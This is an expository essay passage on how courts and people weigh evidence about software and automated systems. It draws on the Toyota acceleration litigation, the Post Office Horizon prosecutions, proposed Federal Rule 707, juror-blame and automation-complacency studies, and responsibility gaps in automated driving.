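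The engineers also found *recursion*, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each call uses more of a region of memory called the stack, which can overwrite other data if it overflows. Toyota had estimated that the software used at most 1,688 of the stack's 4,096 bytes, but the tool that produced this estimate cannot account for recursion. NASA traced the recursion in one of the three places where it occurred and did not analyse the other two.

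The hardware engineers did find a physical fault. A tin whisker, a hair of metal that can grow from a tin surface, had caused a partial short circuit inside a pedal from a complainant's car. A car with this fault responded jerkily and could reach full throttle when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, though releasing the pedal always closed the throttle. In theory, a specific second fault could have opened the throttle without the driver pressing the pedal, but warranty records showed no sign of this happening to customers.

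### What NASA concluded and what the Secretary announced

NASA found that, with the tools used, "software defects that unilaterally cause a UA [unintended acceleration] were not found". The word "unilaterally" excludes defects that do harm only in combination with another fault. NASA also concluded that the electronics as a whole were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. But the engineers wrote that no realistic amount of analysis could prove the system incapable of causing such openings, and that the absence of proof against it "does not vindicate the system".

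These statements are consistent. In the earlier illustration, a machine fault was also an unlikely cause, with a probability of 9 or 15 per cent, but nobody had ruled it out.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, now on its website under a later date (2019), quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as saying that "the verdict is in" and that there is no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. In the same announcement, Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA team, said only that NASA had found no evidence of one. A newspaper reader could easily take the two statements to mean the same thing.

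The Department then turned partly to driver error, and planned research into whether a different placement and design of pedals would make drivers less likely to press the wrong one. It based this on its investigators' examination of crashes and data recorders as well as on ruling out other causes. A recorder showing that the driver never touched the brake is much stronger evidence against her account than a failure to find bugs. The investigators had also identified two mechanical causes, sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator, for which Toyota had recalled nearly eight million cars.

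The recorder in a 2005 Camry stored nothing from the moments before a crash. NASA regarded pressing the wrong pedal as an established cause of some incidents, but the engineers said nobody could accurately estimate how often it happened. Anyone who blamed the driver of a particular 2005 Camry therefore had to rely on other evidence or on ruling out other causes.

### The Bookout trial

Jean Bookout was exiting a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry in September 2007 when, by her account, the car would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, which left long skid marks, and the car ran into an embankment. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

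The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, which runs inside machines. He and his colleagues had read Toyota's code for well over a year in a guarded room, under a confidentiality order. Barr testified that one task in the program, which the court called Task X, calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the safety checks. Corrupting a single bit of the operating system's memory could stop this task while the rest of the program kept running. The throttle would then stay where it was, and the device that should have restarted the computer would not detect the failure. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in a Camry during tests, the car lost control of its throttle. In some circumstances, the driver might have had to take her foot completely off the brake before a backup check would intervene.

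Barr also disputed facts on which NASA had relied. NASA listed error-correcting memory among the protections against flipped bits, but Barr testified that the main processor's working memory in the 2005 Camry lacked it. He estimated worst-case stack use at 94 per cent, before counting recursion, while Toyota's estimate amounted to 41 per cent. A memory fault that becomes dangerous only because the software handles it badly also does not "unilaterally" cause acceleration, so his theory was compatible with most of what NASA had verified.

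Philip Koopman, who later worked on the extended formula for safe following distances, told the jury that Toyota's system had single points of failure, parts whose failure alone could make the car dangerous. He also said that Toyota had not followed accepted practice for safety-critical software, and pointed to thousands of global variables, which are data that any part of a program can change. NASA had noticed the global variables too, but stated that it had not evaluated the standards and processes that manufacturers use to control hazards. Koopman's testimony was about how likely such software was to contain dangerous faults, so it is a reason to raise p in the Bayesian formula.

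The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for the rights of others. Toyota settled confidentially before the jury could decide on punitive damages, so no appeal court reviewed the evidence. It later settled hundreds of other claims. Earlier in the month of the Bookout verdict, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in a case about a 2006 Camry. The plaintiffs in that case complained mainly that the car had no system for letting the brake override the accelerator.

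A civil jury has to decide what is more likely than not, so how strong the plaintiffs' other evidence must be depends on what the search left out. In the illustrative figures, if the clean result leaves a 9 per cent chance of a machine fault, the odds are ten to one against. The other evidence would then have to be more than ten times as likely if the electronics had failed as if they had not. If the result leaves a 15 per cent chance, a factor of about six is enough. The skid marks alone could hardly meet either threshold. They show that Bookout was trying to stop, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake is also trying to stop, and might pull the parking brake too.

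### The rebuttal

In a 2016 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, the embedded-software consultant David Cummings examined the trial and concluded that the theory of causation was not credible. He disclosed that he had worked for industry. He disputed the link between the software and this crash, but a program can be badly designed without having caused a particular accident.

There are good reasons to take the objection seriously, and several come from NASA's findings. Barr showed that the failure was possible, but no one found a trace of it in Bookout's car. For his theory to hold, something must corrupt the memory, the damage must happen to stop that task, the throttle must be far enough open at that moment, and the backup checks must fail to end the acceleration in time. The program must also keep controlling fuel and ignition properly, or the engine would falter.

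NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes. At the engineers' request, the regulator tested a six-cylinder Camry at speeds up to 30 miles per hour, with the throttle open to 35 degrees and no power assistance left in the brakes. The car still slowed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity when the driver pressed the brake pedal with 112 pounds of force. That is a hard push, and a driver who pumps the brakes at large throttle openings can lose the power assistance. But the test makes it harder to explain a car that does not slow at all.

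Barr's supporters can answer that the missing trace proves little. NASA itself noted that the car did not record when its computer restarted, and that nobody could recover the state of the software from before an incident. If a fault of this kind leaves no trace, an investigator would find nothing whether or not it had occurred. That answers one objection to the theory, but it also means there is no trace that could confirm it.

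The plaintiffs paid Barr and Koopman, Cummings had his industry work, and NASA depended on Toyota for much of what it knew about the system, but these ties do not settle who was right either. The jury had to choose between two explanations on the evidence before it, but its choice was not an engineering finding. Cummings did not show that Bookout pressed the wrong pedal, and the cause of the crash remains in dispute.

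### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, prosecutors used the same argument by elimination without any analysis of the software. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, around 2000. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions.

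One of the accused was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. The Post Office said about £74,000 was missing. She blamed Horizon, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for Fujitsu's records of known faults, mostly without success. The prosecution told the jury that thousands of branches used Horizon and that Misra would have noticed a computer fault. In 2010 the jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

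With so many branches, even a rare fault can lead to many false accusations. Suppose 14,000 branches each settle their accounts once a month, and a fault in Horizon creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts out of 2,000. Then 99.95 per cent of the accounts would be free of false shortfalls, and most users would never see a problem, but the fault would still create 84 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters caused another 84, half of the people accused would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system's general reliability is weak evidence about the cases that reach court, since prosecutors select the accounts that look wrong.

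The law made this hard for defendants to argue. A 1984 statute had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended abolishing this requirement, partly because it had become burdensome and partly because the Commission thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data. Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. Courts then returned to an older presumption that machines are working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Once the accused produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working.

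This seems fair for a speedometer, which the defence can have tested. A subpostmaster had only a screen and a printout, and any evidence of a malfunction lay in the records of Fujitsu and the Post Office. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed accounts they could not explain, and because the prosecution would then drop a charge of theft.

If nobody searches for a fault, the chance of finding one, d, is zero, so an investigator who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the software was at fault should still think so at the end. The presumption allowed courts to proceed as though that chance were close to zero. In its study of Toyota, NASA did search for a fault, though the study had gaps.

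In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

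Efforts to change the presumption have moved more slowly. Ladkin and Littlewood, who wrote about specifications and the probability of perfect software, argued with two colleagues in 2020 that the presumption rests on a misunderstanding of how programs fail. Almost all large programs contain defects, and a defect can produce a wrong but plausible figure that no user would notice. The next year they joined several lawyers and engineers in proposing two stages of disclosure. A party relying on a computer system would first hand over its records of the system's known faults, audits and changes. If these gave reason to doubt the system, that party would have to prove that none of the problems had affected the evidence.

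The Ministry of Justice invited evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It wanted to focus on software-generated evidence and leave out ordinary digital material, such as text messages, to avoid slowing down other prosecutions. The distinction is sensible, but a reform would have to draw it precisely. Unless Parliament or the courts replace the presumption, an accused person who suspects a software fault will still have to find the first evidence of it.

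### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts already examine the reliability of expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A party that offers a machine's conclusion without an expert can avoid this examination. It usually needs to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. But a genuine printout from Horizon could still contain a false figure. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the complaint that a current authentication rule confuses whether output is genuine with whether it is accurate.

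To close the gap, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the evidence rules, recommended in May 2025 that a new Rule 707 be published for comment. Under the rule, machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would be admissible only if it met the standards of Rule 702. The proposal exempts simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. The committee voted eight to one, with the Justice Department against, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

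The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice, an organisation of lawyers, objected that the rule could apply to evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others warned that only wealthy parties could afford experts to analyse complicated systems. In its *Report to the Standing Committee*, dated 17 May 2026, the committee recommended no action "at this time". It had revised the draft and planned to study it further.

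Rule 707 is therefore still only a proposal. The committee held an expert panel on it in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rulemaking altogether.

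The definition matters in practice because a rule limited to artificial intelligence would not cover Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software and is the clearest example of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The rule also would not have affected the Bookout trial, which took place in an Oklahoma state court, where the federal rules do not apply. Even in a federal court, it would not have covered the plaintiffs' evidence, because their experts testified in person. The rule would be most useful for verified models in a federal case where a manufacturer submits a verification tool's certificate without calling a witness to explain it.

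### What a court needs before it relies on a model

A court that receives such a certificate should first ask exactly what was proved. NASA verified that the throttle does not stay wide open unless the inputs to the throttle motor's chip demand it. This does not answer Barr, because if a task has stopped and the computer keeps sending the chip a demand for an open throttle, the throttle stays open and the proof remains valid. The proof rules out the chip as the origin of the fault, but has no bearing on faults that begin upstream of it.

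The next step is to identify the result's assumptions and find evidence that they held on the day of the crash. NASA's check of the sensor readings assumed that tasks finished on time, and a court would want to know whether they did in the seconds before the crash. The 2005 Camry kept no record of this, so a lawyer relying on the result would have to warn that nobody can confirm its main assumption. A manufacturer that wants proofs to count in its favour therefore has a reason to build cars that record whether the proofs' assumptions hold.

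A proof about one version of the software may not apply after an update, so the party relying on it has to show which version was running at the time. A result may also not apply to different hardware. When NASA timed Toyota's functions, its tool did not have an exact model of the car's proprietary processor, so the team used the closest commercial equivalent and judged that the results were unlikely to be off by more than 20 per cent. That was reasonable because the functions used less than a tenth of their allotted time, but it would not have been if they had used nine tenths.

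People can easily overlook who supplied the facts for a model, because a helpful and honest supplier can still be wrong. NASA's software team worked in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota provided, and submitted more than 100 requests for information and other actions. In one case, a property of the motor chip failed the check. Toyota's engineers explained that the design documents showed the wrong kind of circuit and that the real one could not fail in that way, so the team set the result aside. The explanation may well be correct, but a court should still be able to question the person who gave it and have somebody inspect the chip.

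Finally, the other side needs enough access to look for what the model left out. An account of Rule 707 published with excerpts from the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) suggests that a judge might have to consider whether opponents and independent researchers had sufficient access to a program, and whether anyone had validated it in circumstances similar to those of the case. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that companies are reluctant to disclose methods that took years and a great deal of money to develop. In the Toyota litigation, Barr's team worked on the code under strict confidentiality, which shows that a court can protect trade secrets while still giving the other side access.

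A right to see the code and fault records is of little use to someone who cannot pay for a year of expert work. Bookout's lawyers could share the cost of Barr's analysis with many other plaintiffs who were suing Toyota, whereas Misra faced the Post Office alone. In cases like Misra's, a court could appoint a neutral expert and charge the party that wants to rely on the software. If that party refuses to disclose the code and fault records, the court should give the clean verification result no weight against the accused person.

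## How information about machine accuracy changes blame and vigilance

Even if a judge gives a clean verification result no weight, a juror who has heard about it may hold it against the driver. Drivers who hear that engineers have verified their car may also watch the road less carefully. Psychologists have studied both reactions, though mostly without mentioning proofs. Their experiments usually vary how accurate a machine is, how accurate people think it is, or how much of the task it performs. The results apply to verified models only if people react to "engineers have proved that this car meets its specification" much as they react to "this car is rarely wrong", and they may not.

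### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars have two drivers, each either a human or a machine. One drives, and the other monitors and can intervene. In some stories, the car is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into the pedestrian, so only the monitor makes a mistake. In others, the car is heading for the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, so both make mistakes. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility for the death from 0 to 100.

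When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one heavily, whether it was a human or a machine. When both did, the answer depended on who was sharing the car. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the average ratings from a study of 786 Americans recruited online:

| Who drives | Who monitors | Rating for the driver | Rating for the monitor |
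|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants rated a machine 11 to 15 points lower when it shared the car with a human rather than another machine, even though it did exactly the same thing in both cases. Before reading about the crash, they had rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so they did not think the machine was less competent.

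The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Across five studies, participants rated the human higher than the machine by about 17 points out of 100 in the first two, 4 in a study of dilemmas where somebody had to die, 11 in one that presented the crash as a newspaper article, and 3 in the last. The last study used the same articles as the one before, but its 2,000 participants were a representative sample of Americans rather than people who do small jobs online. Awad and Levine warn that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both driver and car have failed. A 3-point gap is weak support for that, even though 33 of the 40 demographic groups they compared showed a gap in the same direction.

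In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no special leniency towards machines. Across three studies of driving, medical and military decisions, with 628 participants, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This agrees with Awad and Levine's results for crashes with a single mistake. Studies of this size could easily miss a gap of 3 points.

People do not seem to excuse drivers for being unable to act. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. This is troubling if "ought implies can", because it suggests that a jury may blame a driver even when it understands that she had too little time to act.

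If people blame whoever broke a norm, a proof that the car kept to its rules could increase the blame on the driver. Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A juror who thinks this way might conclude that the driver is guilty because the machine was cleared, and overlook other causes such as a trapped floor mat.

### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

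In an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine that they were jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the researchers used separate groups of 652 and 682 people and five versions of each case. In one version the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and the researchers either did or did not tell participants how often the system was wrong.

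According to AZmed, a company that sells AI software for reading scans, 72.9 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI system had found it, and 50 per cent did when the system had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version.

The researchers told some participants that the system had a *false discovery rate* of 50 per cent, meaning that half the scans it flags have nothing wrong with them. This reduced the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. The reaction makes sense, because a radiologist who disagrees with such a system's flag will be right about half the time.

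When the system also missed the abnormality, the relevant figure is the *false omission rate*, the share of scans it labels normal that are actually abnormal. A low rate suggests the abnormality was hard to see. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that telling participants this rate reduced the share siding with the patient from about half to a third.

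Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report that participants who were not told the AI system's error rate judged radiologists about as harshly when the system had also missed the abnormality as when no AI was used. A radiologist who uses such a system therefore risks more blame if it disagrees with her, and its agreement does not protect her unless jurors learn how accurate it is.

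A verification certificate normally gives neither error rate. A program can meet its specification and still flag many healthy patients, because the false discovery rate also depends on how rare the disease is. If a lawyer tells jurors only that the system is "verified", they may react like the participants who heard no error rate and treat the doctor's disagreement with it as carelessness. The other side should then ask for both rates and the proof's assumptions.

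*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the researchers' follow-up experiment in 2026. They gave 282 participants another case of a missed abnormality and varied how the radiologist had worked. Nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had looked at the scan once, but only 53 per cent if he had looked twice. The second look had not helped the patient, but it may have persuaded participants that the radiologist was exercising his own judgement. Penn State notes that the study did not investigate their reasons. AJMC (2026) adds that the experiment cannot predict what happens in real trials, where jurors hear from witnesses and discuss the case.

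*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes American evidence that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI system's advice. The paper notes that this may not be true in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability. Experts may be better than jurors at judging how much weight to give an accuracy claim or a proof.

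### How responsible people feel

To find out how people judge their own responsibility, rather than someone else's as jurors do, Douer and Meyer tested their responsibility measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The measure is the share of a decision that the machine's output cannot explain. The students acted as factory inspectors and had to reject defective rectangles, which tended to be longer than intact ones. An automatic aid showed a red light when it classified a rectangle as defective and a green light when it classified it as intact.

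Douer and Meyer made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap between the lengths of good and defective items. Working alone, students could expect to sort about 69 per cent of the items correctly in the hard version and about 87 per cent in the easy one. Each student used two aids, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. The calculated share assumes that a person uses the aid as well as possible, while the measured share is based on what the students did.

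| Student's accuracy alone | Aid's accuracy | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the general pattern well, except for students whose aid was much better than they were. These students should have left almost everything to the aid, but they overrated themselves and kept intervening. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. A second experiment with 30 students gave almost the same result, with a measured share of 43 per cent and a calculated share of 12 per cent.

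The students' feelings matched their behaviour fairly closely. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the hard task rated their own contribution at 2.5 with the better aid and 4.3 with the worse one. Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis suggests that these feelings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed. If this holds outside the laboratory, a claim that raises people's opinion of a machine could make them feel less responsible without changing what they do. But the students learned how accurate each aid was by using it and seeing after every item whether they had been right, not by being given a figure.

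In Douer and Meyer's *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one participant worked with an aid while another watched. The observers gave too little weight to the aid's capability when they judged the other person's responsibility. A manager reviewing an accident may make the same mistake and blame an operator who had good reason to trust the machine.

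### Automation complacency

The students trusted a good aid too little, but operators of very reliable machines often have the opposite problem, *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a machine less closely than its failures warrant because it has worked well so far. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges missed few failures.

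These conditions help explain why the students behaved differently. They had only one task, they found out immediately whether they were right, and even the better aid was wrong on about one item in eight. A driver on a motorway has other things to think about and may never have seen the car make a serious mistake.

Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's errors. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced graded about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 45 per cent when it was wrong.

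It is less clear whether merely telling people that a machine is reliable makes them check it less. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told three groups of participants that an automatic aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, though it was right 75 per cent of the time for every group. Over several days, the groups used it in much the same way. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a computer model's stated accuracy affected how far people relied on its predictions, but that the effect depended on how well they then saw the model perform.

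When an aid is wrong a quarter of the time, its users soon notice if its accuracy has been exaggerated. They are much less likely to notice this with a car that rarely fails. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and its owner drives it for 300 hours a year, there is a 97 per cent chance that she will see no such mistake in the first year. Her experience will then seem to confirm any claim that the car never fails.

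A machine's actual quality can also reduce people's effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs, giving some recruiters better AI recommendations than others. Those with the better recommendations spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately.

Warnings do not reliably solve the problem. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary object. The researchers had explained the car's limits and told the drivers they were responsible for supervising it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

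### Proofs that assume an attentive driver

This result is a problem for any proof whose operator model contains a rule such as "if the driver sees the hazard, the driver brakes". A camera in the car could have confirmed that those 21 drivers were watching the road, but they did not respond as the rule predicts.

Improving the machine can also make such an assumption less accurate. Suppose a car fails to react to one hazard in 1,000, and its driver catches 90 per cent of these failures. In a million hazards, the car misses 1,000 and the driver fails to catch 100 of those, so there are 100 crashes. Engineers then correct the software, prove that the correction works, and halve the car's failures to 500. If drivers relax and catch only 80 per cent, there are still 100 crashes. If they catch only 70 per cent, there are 150. These figures are invented, but they show how crashes can rise even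 when a proof about the software is valid.

A manufacturer that relies on drivers should therefore measure their attention under the conditions its customers will face. A trial on a driver's first day with a new car is poor evidence of how attentive that driver will be on the hundredth day. Participants should also see the same advertising as customers, including any claim that engineers have verified the car. If drivers respond too slowly after three months, engineers must change the operator model and run the proof again, or rely instead on a proof that the car can stop by itself.

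### Testing the claim itself

There is strong evidence that jurors' verdicts can depend on what they know about a machine's accuracy, and that people supervise a machine less well after it has worked reliably for some time. The evidence is much weaker on whether people favour machines over humans simply because they are machines, or whether a claim of accuracy is enough to make people careless. A verification claim may therefore influence jurors more than drivers, because jurors have little other information about the machine, while drivers form their own opinion from the car's behaviour.

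None of these studies isolates the effect of a claim of formal proof. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* describes a closely related experiment from March 2020. The researchers recruited 2,000 Americans and varied what an AI system recommended for a cancer patient and whether the doctor followed it. They told every participant that the system had all the relevant regulatory approvals, so the experiment cannot show whether official approval affects how people judge the doctor.

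To test a verification claim, researchers could describe one crash in which neither the car nor the driver brakes, and give every participant the same failure rate for the car. They would then assign participants at random to one of four versions:

- The first gives no further information about the car.
- The second adds that engineers tested the software thoroughly.
- The third adds that engineers proved mathematically that the software meets its specification.
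- The fourth adds the same proof and explains that it assumes the driver responds within ten seconds.

The version about testing is necessary because any reassuring sentence might change people's judgements. The version with the assumption would show whether explaining a proof's limits reduces the blame on the driver or increases it because she did not respond in time. With about 400 people per version, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a ten-point change in the share who hold the driver liable. They should ask about the manufacturer separately, because a proof might increase the blame on a company that seemed to promise the car would not fail.

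The matching experiment on vigilance would give drivers identical cars, present the claim to only some of them, and record where they look and how quickly they respond when the car eventually fails. It would cost far more because each driver can be surprised by a first failure only once, and would have to drive the car for weeks beforehand to become as used to it as an owner.

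## Who answers when an assumption of the model fails

However carefully engineers measure drivers' attention, some drivers will respond later than the operator model allows. Suppose that the motorway car cannot stop by itself and that, in ordinary use, 2 per cent of drivers take more than ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. In a million requests, about 20,000 drivers will be late. The proof that the model never reaches a collision applies only to the other 980,000 requests. Many of the late drivers will take the wheel at eleven seconds, just before the roadworks, but suppose that 200 of them crash. The form of the proof can influence who has to answer for those crashes.

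### How a proof moves blame

The proof shows that if the driver responds within ten seconds, there is no collision. A crash contradicts the proof only if the driver responded within that time. In all 200 crashes this assumption was false, so none of them contradicts the proof, and the manufacturer can truthfully tell a court that its theorem is still true.

The statement is also equivalent to "if not S, then not A". If the proof is valid and the car behaved like the model, any collision shows that the driver was late. An investigator who accepts the proof could therefore treat the wreck alone as evidence against the driver, without checking any records.

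The inference is valid, but most proofs depend on several assumptions, for example that the car sends its request twelve seconds ahead and that the driver can hear the alert. A collision shows only that at least one of them was false. To conclude that the driver was late, an investigator would have to show that the other assumptions held, which was also the difficulty in the Toyota dispute. If the engineers wrote down only the assumption that the driver would respond in time, her lateness will seem to be the only possible cause.

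Even if the driver was late, she did not necessarily do anything wrong. The model assumes that she responds within ten seconds, but she has a duty to do so only if somebody with the authority to impose that duty has imposed it, has told her about it, and has good reason to think she can comply. The assumption and the duty are easy to confuse in English, because "the driver is supposed to respond within ten seconds" can mean either that engineers suppose she does or that she ought to.

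A manufacturer could exploit this. Suppose it fits cheaper sensors that detect roadworks only seven seconds ahead. The proof then fails with the ten-second assumption, but works again if the engineers change the assumption to five seconds. If 15 per cent of drivers need longer than five seconds, though, the proof leaves out 150,000 requests in a million instead of 20,000. There will probably be many more crashes, and the manufacturer can still say that the driver broke the assumption in every one.

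### Who could have done something about the late drivers

Whether a driver should answer for her own crash depends on why she was late taking over, which the model leaves out. Someone who climbed into the back seat to sleep had good reason to know that this was dangerous, but someone who put down a book, found the pedals and took the wheel at thirteen seconds may have done as well as most people could.

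The engineer who wrote the operator model was careless if she took the ten-second figure from a trial of unusually alert volunteers and presented it as true of customers. If she reported that 2 per cent of drivers would be late, and a manager decided to sell the car without a stopping function anyway, the manager bears more of the responsibility.

Unlike any individual driver, the manufacturer can look at all the requests together, so it can predict how many drivers will respond late, even though nobody can name them in advance. If drivers are late independently of one another, there is a 95 per cent chance that the number of late responses in a million will be between about 19,700 and 20,300, which is within about 1.5 per cent of the expected 20,000. The manufacturer therefore has no excuse for being surprised by 20,000 late responses, even if each driver is surprised by her own.

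The authority that approved the car owes the public an explanation if it accepted the proof without asking how many drivers meet the assumption. If it did ask and the manufacturer gave it a false figure, most of the blame returns to the manufacturer.

### Responsibility gaps

In each of these cases, somebody knew about the late drivers or should have known. Philosophers have worried more about harms for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them knows how it will behave and can control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to correct it in time. In that case, neither has enough control to deserve blame.

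A verified car could produce the kind of case Matthias describes if part of it kept learning after the engineers had finished their proof. Suppose the software learns to play a quieter alert for drivers who usually respond quickly, and one of them misses it. Nobody chose that volume, and the proof assumed a fixed one, but somebody did decide not to set a minimum. Matthias's argument applies less strongly to a car whose program never changes, because its designers know its rules even if they misjudge its surroundings.

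Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use the term for four different problems. Each could arise with the motorway car.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | After a careful trial, a new type of headphones comes on the market and happens to block the alert |
| Moral accountability | A person who understands what happened well enough to explain it to those affected | The proof assumes that a neural network detects roadworks, and its engineers cannot say why it missed these |
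| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision to citizens | The authority approved the car because of a confidential proof and may not reveal its assumptions |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to perform it | Each department thinks another one is checking how quickly customers respond |

Only the culpability gap concerns blame. The two accountability gaps can exist even when somebody is clearly at fault, and the lack of active responsibility exists before anyone is hurt. A finished proof may worsen this lack by making people think nothing remains to be done, unless an assurance case names someone to watch each assumption.

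Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy. Under this proposal, the machine should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person should understand both what it can do and their responsibility for it. For the motorway car, this person would have to know about the 20,000 late drivers and have the power to change the design.

### The moral crumple zone

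When responsibility is unclear, people may blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without reliable readings, so it switched off and left the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation they had little practice with. They made serious errors and stalled the aircraft, but the automation's designers had made them the backup for when one of its assumptions failed.

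Uber relied on a human operator to deal with anything its test car's software missed. In March 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities*, the car's sensors detected her about six seconds before the impact, but the software did not determine that it needed to take avoiding action until 1.3 seconds before. The car did not brake or alert the operator. American investigators later found that the software did not allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

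The operator was not watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

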